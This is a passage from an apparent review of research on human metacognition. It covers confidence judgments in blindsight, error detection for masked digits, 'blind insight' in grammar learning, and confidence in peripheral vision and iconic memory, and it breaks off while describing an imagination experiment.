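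Some people regain vision in a blind field through months of practice. In *Metacognition for orientation discrimination*, Cavanaugh, Goris and colleagues (2025) tested seven people between 6 and 26 months after a stroke. All had started at chance in the blind field. Five practised judging the direction of moving stimuli and two practised judging orientation. Afterwards, all seven judged orientation and reported their confidence. Three still performed close to chance (57% correct) and reported high confidence on only 6% of trials. The four who could now do the task reported high confidence on 49%.

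Cavanaugh and colleagues also estimated "meta-uncertainty", the noise in a person's assessment of their own reliability. Larger values mean poorer confidence judgments. It averaged 0.48 where vision had recovered and 0.87 in the patients' intact fields, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the metacognitive system can correctly use signals from the visual pathways that survive a stroke. If so, damage to the primary visual cortex does not by itself ruin confidence judgments, and GY's difficulty may have more to do with the kind of signal he has left, or how suddenly he lost vision, than with a fault in the metacognitive system.

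The results from four recovered patients suggest no large deficit in confidence, but the sample is too small to show that confidence was as good as in the intact field. The three patients who did not recover had a very low meta-uncertainty, 0.013, but this provides little information about their insight because they were nearly guessing and hardly ever reported high confidence. The recovered patients should not be treated as cases of blindsight either, since retraining may have restored some ordinary awareness along with the accuracy.

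Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2024), in *Complete characterisation of residual perception in the blind field of hemianopic patients*, describe a protocol that would fill part of this gap. Patients detect motion and judge its direction while the researchers record their brain activity. The patients also rate their confidence, which allows a calculation of meta-d′ and should show whether patients with blindsight monitor their answers less well than their d′ permits. The researchers collect confidence ratings instead of awareness reports because patients seldom describe what they notice as visual. That is sensible for measuring metacognition, but testing whether metacognition and awareness dissociate requires both reports on the same trials. A patient's diagnosis can't replace the awareness report, because people diagnosed as blind may still notice something. In *Eye metrics often reflect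 visual conscious awareness* (2025), all eight patients with blindness from brain damage reported some vision or non-visual sensation in the blind field, four of them on more than a tenth of trials.

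## Judging one's own answers about stimuli reported as unseen

GY's bets are weak evidence that people can monitor their answers about things they deny seeing, and few patients like him exist. Masking, in which a second image closely follows the stimulus, lets researchers look for the same ability in healthy people. Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, used masking to test whether people can detect their own errors about digits they say they did not see.

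### Errors about masked digits

On most trials, the digit 1, 4, 6 or 9 appeared on a screen for 16 milliseconds. A mask of four letters then appeared around the same spot, starting 16, 33, 50, 66 or 100 milliseconds after the digit first appeared. On one trial in six, only the mask appeared. Participants pressed a left-hand key if the digit was smaller than 5 and a right-hand key if it was larger. They then labelled the digit "seen" or "unseen" and their own answer "correct" or "error".

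In the first experiment, an unpleasant sound followed any answer slower than 550 milliseconds, so participants made errors even about digits they could see. In the second, they only had to answer as fast as they could while staying accurate. Charles and colleagues analysed 13 people in each experiment, after excluding seven for technical problems or unsuitable patterns of "seen" reports.

In a pilot study, most people pressed "error" on every unseen trial. Their metacognitive sensitivity on these trials couldn't be measured, because their judgments never varied. The experimenters therefore told participants in the main study that even a random answer had a 50% chance of being right, and that when they hadn't seen the digit, they should guess whether their answer was correct. The pilot suggests that people don't use whatever insight they have on such trials unless asked to.

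The table gives the results for unseen trials. Charles and colleagues analysed these trials only at the three shortest delays, because people nearly always saw the digit at the longer ones.

| | Speeded experiment | Less hurried experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 50%, as expected from guessing | Slightly above 50% |
| d′ | Not above zero at any delay | Above zero at 33 and 50 ms |
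| meta-d′ | Above zero at 16, 33 and 50 ms | Above zero at 33 and 50 ms |

In both experiments, when people said they had not seen a digit, their judgments of their own answers about it still partly tracked whether those answers were correct. *Working Memory and Consciousness* presents this as strong evidence for unconscious metacognition.

Charles and colleagues also report that meta-d′ exceeded d′ on unseen trials, but this finding is less secure. The difference was significant in both experiments when they pooled the three delays. Of the four separate comparisons at 33 and 50 milliseconds, only the one at 50 milliseconds in the speeded experiment would pass an ordinary two-tailed test. They also write in their discussion that the two measures did not differ in the second experiment.

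There were also few usable trials per person. Each participant had about 200 trials at the 33 and 50 millisecond delays combined and called roughly half of them unseen, leaving about 100. Rahnev recommends at least that many for tasks with a d′ above 1, and d′ was not that high here. The group averages are more reliable than any one person's score, but they come from 13 people.

### Glimpses, habits and late evidence

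Some of the "unseen" digits may have been faintly visible. Participants said "seen" on only 3% or 4% of the trials without a digit. In signal detection terms, this means they required evidence almost two standard deviations above the average for a blank trial, so they would have reported many faint glimpses as "unseen". Rausch and Zehetleitner also found that people were stricter about reporting visibility than confidence. In the second experiment, a single signal with a higher threshold for "seen" than for "correct" could therefore produce above-chance self-judgments, as it did for the imaginary observer of striped patterns. A graded scale might have recorded the faint glimpses, but Charles and colleagues used two options because participants already had to give three responses per trial.

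The shortest delay, 16 milliseconds, is a better test. People could not distinguish trials with a digit from trials without one, so a strict threshold for reporting a digit as seen could have concealed little awareness. Their meta-d′ at this delay was above zero in the speeded experiment (p = 0.03) but not in the other one, and Charles and colleagues describe these trials as lacking metacognitive ability. The consistent evidence of insight comes from the 33 and 50 millisecond delays, where partial awareness is much harder to exclude.

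In the speeded experiment, people's answers were at chance but their judgments of those answers were better than chance. A single signal, read once, can't produce this pattern, but evidence that arrives after the answer can. Suppose a participant in a hurry presses a key at random, so that her answers have a d′ of zero, and weak evidence about the digit, with a d′ of 0.5, arrives just afterwards. If she says "correct" whenever the late evidence favours the key she pressed, she will say it after 60% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones.

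Charles and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and it fits the weaker result in the less hurried experiment. It also makes the finding less remarkable, because the participant need not have evaluated her own thinking. She could have judged the digit a second time and compared the result with the key she remembered pressing. An experimenter could test this by asking for a second answer about the digit. If this explanation is right, the participant in the example would get 60% of these second answers right, the same as for her self-judgments, which would then show no sign of further insight. Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, report accurate confidence with chance-level answers in a rule-learning task, a result that needs separate treatment.

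People might also judge their answers by how it felt to give them. Someone who notices that she pressed a key unusually fast can infer that she probably guessed. In *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection*, Charles, King and Dehaene (2014) looked again at six people from the speeded experiment and found that errors were faster than correct answers on seen trials but not on unseen ones. This is evidence against speed as the cue on unseen trials, although a sample of six could easily miss a small difference.

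The same analysis includes another possible cue, the hand used to respond. Participants pressed the right-hand key more often and made more errors with it, perhaps because most were right-handed and used that hand for fast guesses. They could therefore have judged their own accuracy better than chance by distrusting every right-hand answer, although this should not have affected meta-d′, which allows for such habits.

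### Awareness and the tilt of stripes

Jachs, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *On the independence of visual awareness and metacognition*, compared metacognitive sensitivity at different levels of awareness. In three experiments, people judged the tilt of a striped patch and rated both their awareness of it and their confidence on every trial. They were much better at telling the tilts apart (d′) when they reported more awareness, but their metacognitive sensitivity changed far less. *Similar history biases for distinct prospective decisions of self-performance* replicated the effect of awareness on d′ in 15 people.

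This is hard to explain if the answer and the confidence rating come from the same signal. On the standard model, if d′ is three times as high on aware trials as on unaware ones, meta-d′ should be about three times as high too. If meta-d′ barely changes, either the confidence ratings fail to reflect much of the information available on aware trials, or they reflect some information on unaware trials that the answers did not. Jachs and colleagues conclude that their data challenge models in which both judgments are based on the same input, as well as the common view that metacognition is closely tied to conscious states.

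But sorting trials by reported awareness can create this pattern even when there is only one signal. The imaginary observer in the one-signal example has a d′ of 1 and says "seen" when the evidence is more than 2 units from the midpoint. If a researcher splits her flashes by that report, her d′ is 0.9 for the unseen ones and 2.7 for the seen ones. Her "sure" ratings on the unseen flashes correspond to a meta-d′ of about 0.8. Suppose that among the seen flashes she says "very sure" when the evidence is more than 2.5 units from the midpoint. She will say it for 34% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones, which corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 0.6, slightly lower than for the unseen flashes even though her d′ is three times as high.

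This happens because every flash she calls "seen" has strong evidence behind it. She is nearly always right about these flashes, and the strength of the evidence is little further help in identifying her few wrong answers. The example assumes that she bases her awareness report on the same evidence as her answer, but Rausch and Zehetleitner's results suggest that real people do so only partly. The findings on tilt therefore count against a single-signal account only to the extent that awareness ratings draw on something other than the evidence behind the answer.

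### The early error signal

Charles and colleagues recorded participants' electrical and magnetic brain activity while they judged the masked digits. The researchers were looking for the error-related negativity (ERN), a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp. It peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a person presses the wrong key, which is too early for it to be a reaction to feedback.

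The ERN was clear on seen trials in both experiments and undetectable on unseen ones, even when people had correctly judged their own answers. The most informative comparison was among trials with a 50 millisecond delay in the speeded experiment. The display was the same on all of these trials, but errors produced an ERN only when people said "seen".

Charles and colleagues propose that people have two ways of monitoring their answers. One is an all-or-none check of a single response, which they explain with a model published by Antoine Del Cul and colleagues in 2009. In this model, the brain processes a digit along two routes at once. A fast, unconscious route can trigger a key press by itself, while a slower, conscious route works out which key the instructions require. If the fast route has already triggered a "smaller" press when the slow route arrives at "larger", the mismatch produces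 an ERN, and the person can realize that the press was wrong. If the digit never becomes conscious, the slow route has no result to compare with the press.

People can also judge their own answers by a statistical estimate that does not require awareness of the stimulus. As in the signal detection model of confidence, stronger evidence means a higher estimated probability of being right. These judgments are more accurate than chance over many trials, but people can't use them to tell with near certainty that a particular answer is wrong.

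A graded signal can explain how people recognize individual errors on seen trials so reliably if it is strong and arrives late, although Charles and colleagues argue that it can't. At the longest delay, participants correctly judged 97% of their answers. With a d′ of 4 instead of 0.5, the hurried participant in the earlier example would judge 98% of her answers correctly. Near-certain error detection and a vague hunch could differ in the amount of late evidence.

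The sudden appearance of the ERN on seen trials is better evidence for a separate check, but seen and unseen trials were not matched for performance. Even at the same delay, people judged both the digit and their own answers much more accurately on seen trials. The ERN also grew with the delay on seen trials. A single error signal that depends on how much a person knows about the digit could be large on seen trials and too small to detect on unseen ones. With only two categories of visibility, it is difficult to tell whether the ERN appears abruptly or grows steeply but continuously as visibility increases.

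In the less hurried experiment, the magnetic recordings showed a brief difference between errors and correct answers on unseen trials. Charles and colleagues traced it to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area deep in the middle of the frontal lobes, and suggest that this activity might contribute to people's judgments of their answers on those trials. But it can't be the only source of those judgments, because they were also above chance in the speeded experiment, where the recordings showed no such difference.

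### Reading the required answer from brain activity

The two-route model predicts that when someone presses the wrong key, her brain also represents the right one. In their 2014 analysis, Charles and colleagues trained pattern-recognition software to identify from the recordings of a single trial where the digit had appeared, which key the person pressed, which key she should have pressed, and whether she was right.

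The software could identify the digit's position and the pressed key on both seen and unseen trials. It could identify the required key and whether the answer was correct only on seen trials. On seen trials, the more the signals for the pressed and required keys differed, the more likely the software was to classify the answer as an error. These results fit the model.

However, it is not independent support, because the six people analysed were among the 13 in the speeded experiment. The other seven had made too few errors with one hand or the other. The claim that the brain represents the required key separately from the pressed one also depends heavily on error trials, where the two keys differ. On those trials alone, the software's average performance was not above chance for the whole recording, although it succeeded during a short period in three of the six people.

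The failure on unseen trials is even harder to interpret. The speeded experiment had shown that people could judge the accuracy of their answers on unseen trials better than chance, so their brains must have contained some information about accuracy. The software did not find that information, so it could also have missed a weak representation of the required key.

The same task has been used to study schizophrenia, in which the ERN is often smaller than usual. *Conscious and unconscious performance monitoring* (2017) compared 13 patients with 13 healthy people of similar age and reports that the patients had a smaller ERN on conscious trials. On unconscious trials, both groups judged their errors better than chance. The paper concludes that schizophrenia impairs conscious but not unconscious monitoring, which would mean that the two are separate systems. The healthy group also provides a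 small replication of the original finding about unseen digits.

These results do not establish the conclusion about two systems. Two groups can both perform above chance without being equally good, and 13 people per group is too few to show that they are equally good. Rouy, Roger and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved electrophysiological markers of confidence in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, warn that patients often do worse on the task itself, which lowers their metacognitive scores whether or not their insight is impaired.

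The division into conscious and unconscious trials may also have differed between the groups. *Disruption of Conscious Access in Schizophrenia* (Berkovitch, Dehaene and Gaillard, 2017) describes repeated findings that patients need a stronger stimulus to perceive it consciously, although their unconscious processing seems normal. A patient might therefore not see a digit that a healthy person just manages to see. If so, the patients' unseen trials would have included some with relatively good information about the digit, making it easier for them to judge their own answers.

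### Three ways to miss an error

Researchers had reported an ERN after errors that people did not notice long before the experiments with masked digits. This seems to contradict the finding that the ERN occurs only when people see the stimulus. Charles and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing three reasons why a person might miss an error.

A participant may not notice her own action. In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had people look away from a target as soon as it appeared. Participants sometimes glanced at it first without realizing, and the error-related negativity (ERN) was as large after these unnoticed glances as after the ones they reported. They could see the target and knew where they were supposed to look, so they lacked only awareness of what their eyes had done.

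A participant may notice her key press but be confused about which answer was right. This can happen when a target letter appears among other letters that call for a different key. Several experiments of this type also found an error-related negativity (ERN) after unreported errors.

Or she may not have seen the stimulus, as in the experiments with masked digits. Only this kind of failure bears directly on whether people can monitor their answers about stimuli they did not consciously perceive. An ERN after an unnoticed glance would show, at most, that the brain can register an error about a visible target without the person knowing she made it.

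Researchers dispute whether the error-related negativity (ERN) is as large for unnoticed errors as for noticed ones. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, count eleven studies that replicated the finding of equal ERNs and six that found larger ones for noticed errors. They suspect that many supposedly unnoticed errors were half-noticed. Someone with a vague sense of having made an error may not think it worth reporting, and its ERN is then included in the average for unnoticed errors.

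In a test of this, people did a task with clearly visible stimuli, said whether each answer was right, and then bet money on that judgment. When people had made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the brain response was no larger than after correct answers they were confident about. When they bet little, the response was intermediate, whether they had been right or wrong. The main comparison used only high bets, and a cautious person who bets high is probably very sure, so the usual objection that cautious people bet low even when they are confident is weak here.

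Shalgi and Deouell concluded that there was no clear-cut electrical evidence that the brain detects errors unconsciously. Some results don't fit their account. Steinhauser and Yeung used payments to make people either strict or lenient about reporting errors. If strict reporters leave out the doubtful errors, the errors they do report should have a larger average error-related negativity (ERN) than those reported by lenient reporters, but the ERN was the same size under both payment schemes. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* still describes the link between the ERN and awareness of errors as "not unequivocal".

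Shalgi and Deouell's experiment does not contradict the above-chance judgments about unseen digits, which occurred without an ERN. They accept that people forced to guess whether they were right might use a hunch based on a rough unconscious evaluation of the evidence. Their own argument applies to what they call slips, where the person had enough information to answer correctly but responded too soon or lost concentration. In a mistake, the person lacked that information, so they can't detect the error either. Most errors about unseen digits are probably mistakes in this sense, which would explain why people are so much worse at judging them.

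A more recent experiment found the opposite dissociation, error awareness without an ERN. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, had people identify a letter in the middle of a row and ignore the identical letters on either side of it. Participants knew that the middle letter always called for a different key from the others. On a third of the trials, only a mask appeared in the middle. Participants could not know the right answer on these trials, but those who accidentally responded to the outer letters could know that they were wrong.

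Of the 33 people tested, 21 noticed these errors often enough for the researchers to analyse their brain activity. They correctly reported 82% of them, almost the same proportion as when the middle letter was visible. The errors were followed by a normal error positivity, a later brain response associated with becoming aware of an error, but apparently not by an ERN. The absence of an ERN is uncertain because no answer could be correct on these trials, so Dumsky and colleagues had to use correct answers from trials with a visible letter as the baseline. They found no sign of an ERN when the baseline came from trials with the shorter of two mask delays. With the longer delay, they found a small but significant difference, which they attribute to the effect of the delay on the baseline itself.

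If the result is right, a person can be fully aware of an error without producing an ERN, as long as she doesn't know the correct answer. The ERN may therefore have been missing on unseen-digit trials because participants had not worked out which key was right, whether or not they had some faint experience of the digit. So its absence can't confirm that people who said "unseen" experienced nothing.

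Dumsky's participants also accurately judged their answers to a target that wasn't there, using only the letters they could see and the key they knew they had pressed. People couldn't do this with the masked digits, because the letters in the mask were the same on every trial and gave no clue to the right answer. Any insight they had must have come from the digit itself or from how they responded to it.

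## Confidence that tracks accuracy when answers are at chance

When people had to answer quickly in the masked-digit experiment, their answers were no better than chance, but they could still partly tell which ones were right. Evidence that arrived after the key press could explain this. In 2014, Scott and colleagues reported the same pattern, which they named blind insight, in a task with no time limit and fully visible stimuli.

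### Artificial grammar learning

Arthur Reber introduced the letter-string task in 1967, and Dienes and Seth later used it to test bets. The experimenter draws a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route through the diagram spells a string that obeys the "grammar", such as MVXVV. Volunteers memorize or copy some of these strings before they are told about the rules, and then judge which new strings fit. According to Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, people can get about 65% right after a few minutes of training.

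Researchers often use the guessing and zero-correlation criteria to judge whether this knowledge is unconscious. It meets the guessing criterion if people beat chance when they say they are guessing, and the zero-correlation criterion if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Dienes (2004), in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*, credits Cheesman and Merikle with bringing the guessing criterion into modern research in the 1980s. Cheesman and Merikle flashed one of four colour words, followed by a mask, and shortened the delay between the two until people believed they were right only 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. People were actually right 66% of the time.

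One person can meet the guessing criterion and fail the zero-correlation criterion. Suppose she calls 50 answers guesses and gets 60% of them right, and is sure of another 50 and gets 80% of them right. Her accuracy when guessing shows that she has some unconscious knowledge, and her higher accuracy when she is sure shows that some of her knowledge is conscious. Dienes and Scott report that grammar experiments usually find this mixture.

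Both tests depend on how people use words, so someone who calls a weak hunch a "guess", or uses "fairly sure" inconsistently, may seem to have more unconscious knowledge than she does. The tests also apply only to what Dienes and Scott call judgment knowledge, the knowledge that a particular string fits, and not to structural knowledge, the knowledge of the rules or patterns that make it fit. Native speakers often know that a sentence is grammatical without knowing why, so only their judgment knowledge is conscious. In one experiment, 25 volunteers attributed 81% of their answers to guesswork or to intuition (some confidence but no idea why). They were right on about 65% of these answers, compared with 76% of those they attributed to rules or memory.

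### Selecting people who perform at chance

Scott and colleagues pooled all eight standard grammar experiments that Scott's laboratory had run in five years, with 450 students in total. Each student studied 15 or 16 strings from one of two grammars, then judged 60 or 64 new strings, half from each grammar. Each new string was therefore right for half of the students and wrong for the other half. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 50 (a coin toss) to 100 (certain), and the researchers counted any rating above 50 as confident.

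The researchers wanted to study students who had learned nothing, but a low score may only be bad luck. Suppose 200 people all know enough to be right 60% of the time, and each judges 16 strings. About 57 of them will get half or fewer right, averaging 45%. On the standard model, if people are sure whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from the midpoint, they will be sure of 38% of their right answers and 26% of their wrong ones. These percentages are the same for lucky and unlucky people, because luck changes how many answers are right but not how confidence depends on the evidence. The 57 people would therefore seem to have blind insight when they have ordinary knowledge and a bad score. If they judged another 16 strings, they would be right about 60% of the time and would no longer seem to have blind insight.

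Scott and colleagues therefore selected people on their early answers and analysed their later ones. The 53 people with a d′ of zero or less on the first half of the test had a d′ of 0.20 on the second half. This was significantly above zero, so some of them had been unlucky on the first half. Selecting on the first three quarters instead gave 33 people, whose d′ on the last quarter was −0.06. The Bayes factor was 0.19, so the data were about five times as likely if the group's true d′ was zero as if it was similar to that of the successful students.

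In the last quarter, these 33 people were right on 50% of the answers they had some confidence in and 42% of those they called guesses. Their type-2 d′ was 0.23 (standard error 0.10, p = 0.028), about the same as for the 165 people who had scored above chance. Their meta-d′ was 1.10, compared with 0.72 in the above-chance group, but the difference was not significant.

Selecting on separate answers was a good safeguard, but it left only a quarter of the test, or 15 or 16 strings per person. Barrett and colleagues simulated people with 50 trials each and found that estimates of meta-d′ were biased and varied more than estimates of d′, so the figure of 1.10 is very imprecise. Only 198 of the 450 students could be included, because the formulas fail if, for example, someone makes no confident errors in the last quarter. The 33 people gave roughly 500 answers and called about 220 of them guesses.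 Of these guesses, 42% were right, about 17 fewer than the 50% expected by chance, and the effect depends on that shortfall. When the researchers controlled for whether the answer was "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" in the 27 people for whom this was possible, the effect of confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

### Why the standard theory forbids it

In signal detection theory, a person with a d′ of zero can't have any insight if her answers and her confidence use the same evidence. Let G(range) be the share of grammatical strings whose evidence falls in a given range, and U(range) the same share for ungrammatical strings. The formulas that Barrett and colleagues derive then amount to this:

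sure when right = [G(above upper threshold) + U(below lower threshold)] ÷ [G(above criterion) + U(below criterion)]

sure when wrong = [U(above upper threshold) + G(below lower threshold)] ÷ [U(above criterion) + G(below criterion)]

The two formulas are the same except that G and U are swapped. If d′ is zero and the two bell curves are equally wide, G and U are equal for every range. The person is then sure just as often when she is wrong as when she is right, wherever she puts her thresholds.

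Unequal curves could break this rule, so Scott and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times with a d′ of zero and more variable evidence from grammatical strings. They used the largest difference in variance plausible given the students' ratings of how familiar each string felt. Only 1% of the simulations produced a type-2 d′ as high as 0.23. Sampling error alone would do so about as often, so unequal curves make such a result barely more likely.

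A criterion that shifts from string to string could also make d′ look lower than it is. The researchers simulated people with a true d′ of 0.46 and a criterion that shifted widely. The measured d′ averaged 0.26, but it was as low as zero in only 0.2% of the simulations.

A University of Sussex news release quotes a member of the research team as saying that existing theories of metacognition "are wrong". Anil Seth, one of the researchers, wrote in the NeuroBanter blog post *I just dropped in (to see what condition my condition was in)* that theories based on signal detection are "at the very least, incomplete". Seth's more careful claim is better. If the result is sound, people either base their confidence on information they don't use for their answers, or use the same information very differently for each. But they could still weigh each kind of evidence as signal detection theory describes.

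### Possible explanations

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, offer a model in which confidence has its own information. One sample of evidence determines the answer, and another sample, partly correlated with it, informs the confidence rating. The person works out how likely her answer is to be right, much as she would judge someone else's. If the evidence behind the answer is nearly all noise and the evidence behind the confidence is not, she will answer at chance but still have some insight. (Fleming and Daw write that this happens as the noise in the decision evidence approaches zero, which must be a slip, since her answers would then be almost perfect.)

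The extra information could be very slight. If the answers are random, a type-2 d′ of 0.23 requires confidence evidence with a d′ of only 0.23. Someone who used that evidence to choose her answers would get about 55% of them right. The model doesn't explain why people with plenty of time would fail to use this evidence.

The students might fail to use the information when answering because it arrives late. Scott and colleagues reply that the students had no reason to answer before they were ready. They also cite an earlier comparison in which type-2 d′ was 0.10 lower (standard error 0.18) when people rated their confidence after answering than when they did both at once. That comparison can't exclude a modest benefit from waiting. Answering may also provide information. Fleming and Daw describe an anagram experiment in which confidence tracked accuracy better when people rated it after deciding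 than before.

Scott and colleagues also suggest that expectations could supply the missing information. In predictive processing theories of the brain, higher areas send predictions down to lower areas, which send back the errors. These predictions might change the evidence that people use to judge their confidence. The researchers present this idea as speculation, and it doesn't yet imply any result that would distinguish expectations from other kinds of extra information.

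None of these proposals fits the percentages very well. If half of all answers are right, and confident answers are right more often than guesses, then confident answers must be right more than half the time. If answers were random and confidence relied on separate evidence, a type-2 d′ of 0.23 should give about 54% correct for confident answers and 45% for guesses. The observed figures were 50% and 42%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The difference may be sampling error, or something may have made guesses wrong more often than chance.

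Slips of the finger would produce this pattern. Suppose someone's knowledge makes her right 60% of the time, but she sometimes presses the wrong key, notices, and reports no confidence. She will be right on only 40% of those answers, and they will pull her overall score towards chance. But if slips were the explanation, the confident answers should be at least as far above 50% as the guesses are below it. That means at least 58% correct, and they were significantly less accurate than that.

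A preference for one grammar could also have pulled the guesses down. If most people find the strings of one grammar more natural, students who studied the other grammar will tend to guess wrong. The two-grammar design balances this over the whole sample, but selecting low scorers would pick out the people whose preference worked against them. Anything they had learned would then raise their confident answers back towards 50%. If so, most of the 33 should have studied the same grammar. The data are public, so other researchers could check this. Dienes and Scott provide some evidence against the idea. They used grammars from the same source and found that it made no difference which one people had studied, although they tested only 25 people.

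The standard deviation of the 33 d′ scores was about 0.63, no larger than random guessing on 15 or 16 strings would produce. The spread is therefore no evidence that the average d′ of zero came from mixing people who were truly above chance with people who were truly below it.

### Later work

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the experiment directly. This is a serious gap because the effect had a p-value of 0.028 in 33 people, who were selected with a second cut-off after the first had failed. An experiment designed to test this effect could give each person several hundred test strings and fix the cut-off in advance.

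Research on related effects has grown quickly, but most of it compares average confidence between conditions. In a 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev counts well over 50 studies in the past 15 years and defines a dissociation as higher confidence in one condition than in another, with equal or lower accuracy. For example, someone might tell apples from oranges as accurately as apples from peaches, but feel more confident when the choice includes oranges. Such a difference isn't evidence of metacognitive sensitivity in people who answer at chance.

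### What was unconscious

The students saw every string clearly and could look at it for as long as they liked. The 33 people could not tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, so blind insight separates monitoring from first-order accuracy, not from visual awareness.

This finding also poses a problem for both tests of unconscious knowledge. By the zero-correlation criterion, these people had some conscious judgment knowledge, because their confidence tracked their accuracy. Yet their answers overall showed no knowledge to be conscious of. The guessing criterion would not count reliably wrong guesses as evidence of unconscious knowledge, although these must also depend on some information about the strings.

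The experiment doesn't show that the monitoring itself was unconscious. Scott and colleagues suggest that people may detect their errors implicitly and express this as lower confidence, but a student could also have consciously felt uneasy about an answer without knowing why. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that monitoring requires experience, and bears on it only indirectly. If confidence can draw on evidence that the answer does not use, good insight into an answer need not mean that the person had good conscious access to the evidence behind it.

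The NeuroBanter post raises the possibility that judging one's own perception helps to produce conscious experience instead of merely reporting it. When a reader asked why blind insight would support this, Seth called it "the highly speculative bit" and said that testing it would require new models and experiments. The grammar experiments can't test it because they measured what people knew about the strings, not how the strings looked to them.

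## Conscious experience with poor insight into accuracy

Someone with the opposite dissociation would see a stimulus clearly and answer questions about it well above chance, but be unable to tell which answers were right. The blindsight patient SL, who reported glimpses of patterns, isn't an example because most of her answers were close to guesses. Healthy people are better candidates, but they misjudge their own perception in three ways that are easy to confuse.

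People can be too confident overall, their confidence can fail to separate correct answers from errors, or they can be wrong about where an experience came from, as when a dreamer takes a dream for real life. None of these failings implies the others. The imaginary observer with a d′ of 1 and confidence thresholds 1 unit from the midpoint was sure of 45% of her correct answers and 22% of her wrong ones. If the signal and the noise both become 1.5 times as large and she keeps her old thresholds, she will be sure of 63% of her correct answers and 39% of her wrong ones. She will be more confident without being more accurate, but her meta-d′ will still be 1, so she will be able to tell her right answers from her wrong ones as well as before.

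### Confidence at the edge of vision

Most people have the impression of a detailed scene that stretches to the edges of vision, although the eye registers little fine detail there. Hakwan Lau, Brian Odegaard and others attribute this impression to "inflation", in which people overrate what they see in the periphery. Their main evidence is that people are more willing to report a stimulus in the periphery than in central vision, and in an unattended place than in an attended one, even when they perform equally well in both. In a 2018 experiment by Odegaard and colleagues, crowded displays that imitated peripheral vision also made people more confident. One proposed mechanism, similar to the example above, is that the evidence is noisier and people don't adjust their thresholds to allow for it.

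On that account, inflation makes people overconfident but need not reduce their metacognitive sensitivity. Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, measured both. In each trial, the 12 participants saw two photographs for a twentieth of a second each. One had a hole in the middle, and the other showed only the middle. Participants said whether each scene was a beach, desert, mountain or forest, then chose the answer they were more confident about. The experimenters varied the size of the hole and of the visible middle to make the scenes easier or harder to categorize.

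People were overconfident about the periphery. They were equally confident in their central and peripheral answers only when their expected performance was better in the centre, by 0.9 standard units on average (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 1.58). For example, someone who got 50% of the peripheral scenes right would have to get about 82% of the central ones right to be equally confident in both.

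Yet their choices also tracked their accuracy. The whole picture had a radius of 400 pixels. People could still get half of the peripheral scenes right with a hole 389 pixels in radius when they preferred their peripheral answer, but only 344 pixels when they didn't. For central scenes, they also needed to see less to get half right when they preferred their answer, with a visible radius of 37 pixels rather than 101. Some photographs were easier than others, which probably helped people recognize their better answers.

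People may have been overconfident about the periphery because they saw more of the picture. At equal performance, the visible outer ring covered about four times the area of the visible middle. Sharvashidze and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that covering a large area is part of what peripheral vision does. They also didn't ask how clear or detailed the scenes looked, so the experiment shows inflated confidence but doesn't establish that the experience itself was inflated.

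People are not always overconfident about their peripheral vision. In an earlier experiment with a similar method, people judged the tilt of stripes and were underconfident in the periphery. Pruitt, Knotts and Odegaard (2024) found that confidence mostly matched performance at various distances from the centre of vision, and that metacognitive efficiency was consistent across those distances. Sharvashidze and colleagues suggest that people trust peripheral vision for tasks it does well, such as taking in a whole scene, and distrust it for fine detail. If so, a general tendency to overrate the periphery is unlikely to explain why the whole visual field seems detailed.

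### Letters that fade from memory

Researchers have a similar dispute about what people experience just after a picture disappears. People can retrieve almost any item from a large display if asked about it within a few hundred milliseconds. Psychologists call the brief store that holds these items iconic memory. Far fewer items enter working memory, which holds information for seconds. Some researchers conclude that people consciously see much more than they can report, while others conclude that people only seem to see more.

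Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, compared people's insight into iconic memory and working memory. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. A ring of letters appeared for a quarter of a second. Either 250 milliseconds or 8 seconds later, the screen showed one of the letters, and participants clicked where it had been and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program added a letter after each correct answer and removed one after each error, which kept accuracy near 50% at both delays. The analysis included only trials with at least four positions, so 50% was well above chance.

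The 101 participants could handle more letters at the short delay, but their confidence predicted their accuracy less well. The area under the type-2 ROC curve was about 0.03 lower, though still above the chance level of 0.5.

Comay and colleagues also predicted inflated confidence at the short delay, but their planned analysis found the reverse. An exploratory model that allowed the delay to affect right and wrong answers differently found slightly higher confidence in wrong answers at the short delay (p = 0.048), as predicted. This increase disappeared in a third model, which also let the effects vary from person to person and fitted the data much better. Both exploratory models found a smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers at the short delay, but this is the same finding as the lower metacognitive sensitivity.

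Comay and colleagues interpret the lower sensitivity as a sign that people have less conscious access to iconic memory. This assumes that metacognitive sensitivity measures consciousness. Without that assumption, people may have vividly experienced the whole ring but been poor at judging their answers about it. The longer delay also gave people more time to reflect, which may have improved their confidence judgments. Comay and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Vandenbroucke and colleagues, which they argue did not depend on the length of the delay.

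### Imagining the pattern one is looking for

People can also judge their answers fairly well without knowing what produced the evidence behind them. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) had people look for faint tilted stripes in flickering noise. The stripes gradually appeared over two seconds on half of the trials, and the rest contained only noise. In separate blocks of trials, participants imagined the same stripes they were looking for, perpendicular stripes, or nothing. After each trial, they said whether stripes had been present and rated their confidence. The analysis included 102 people in the first experiment and 111 in the second.

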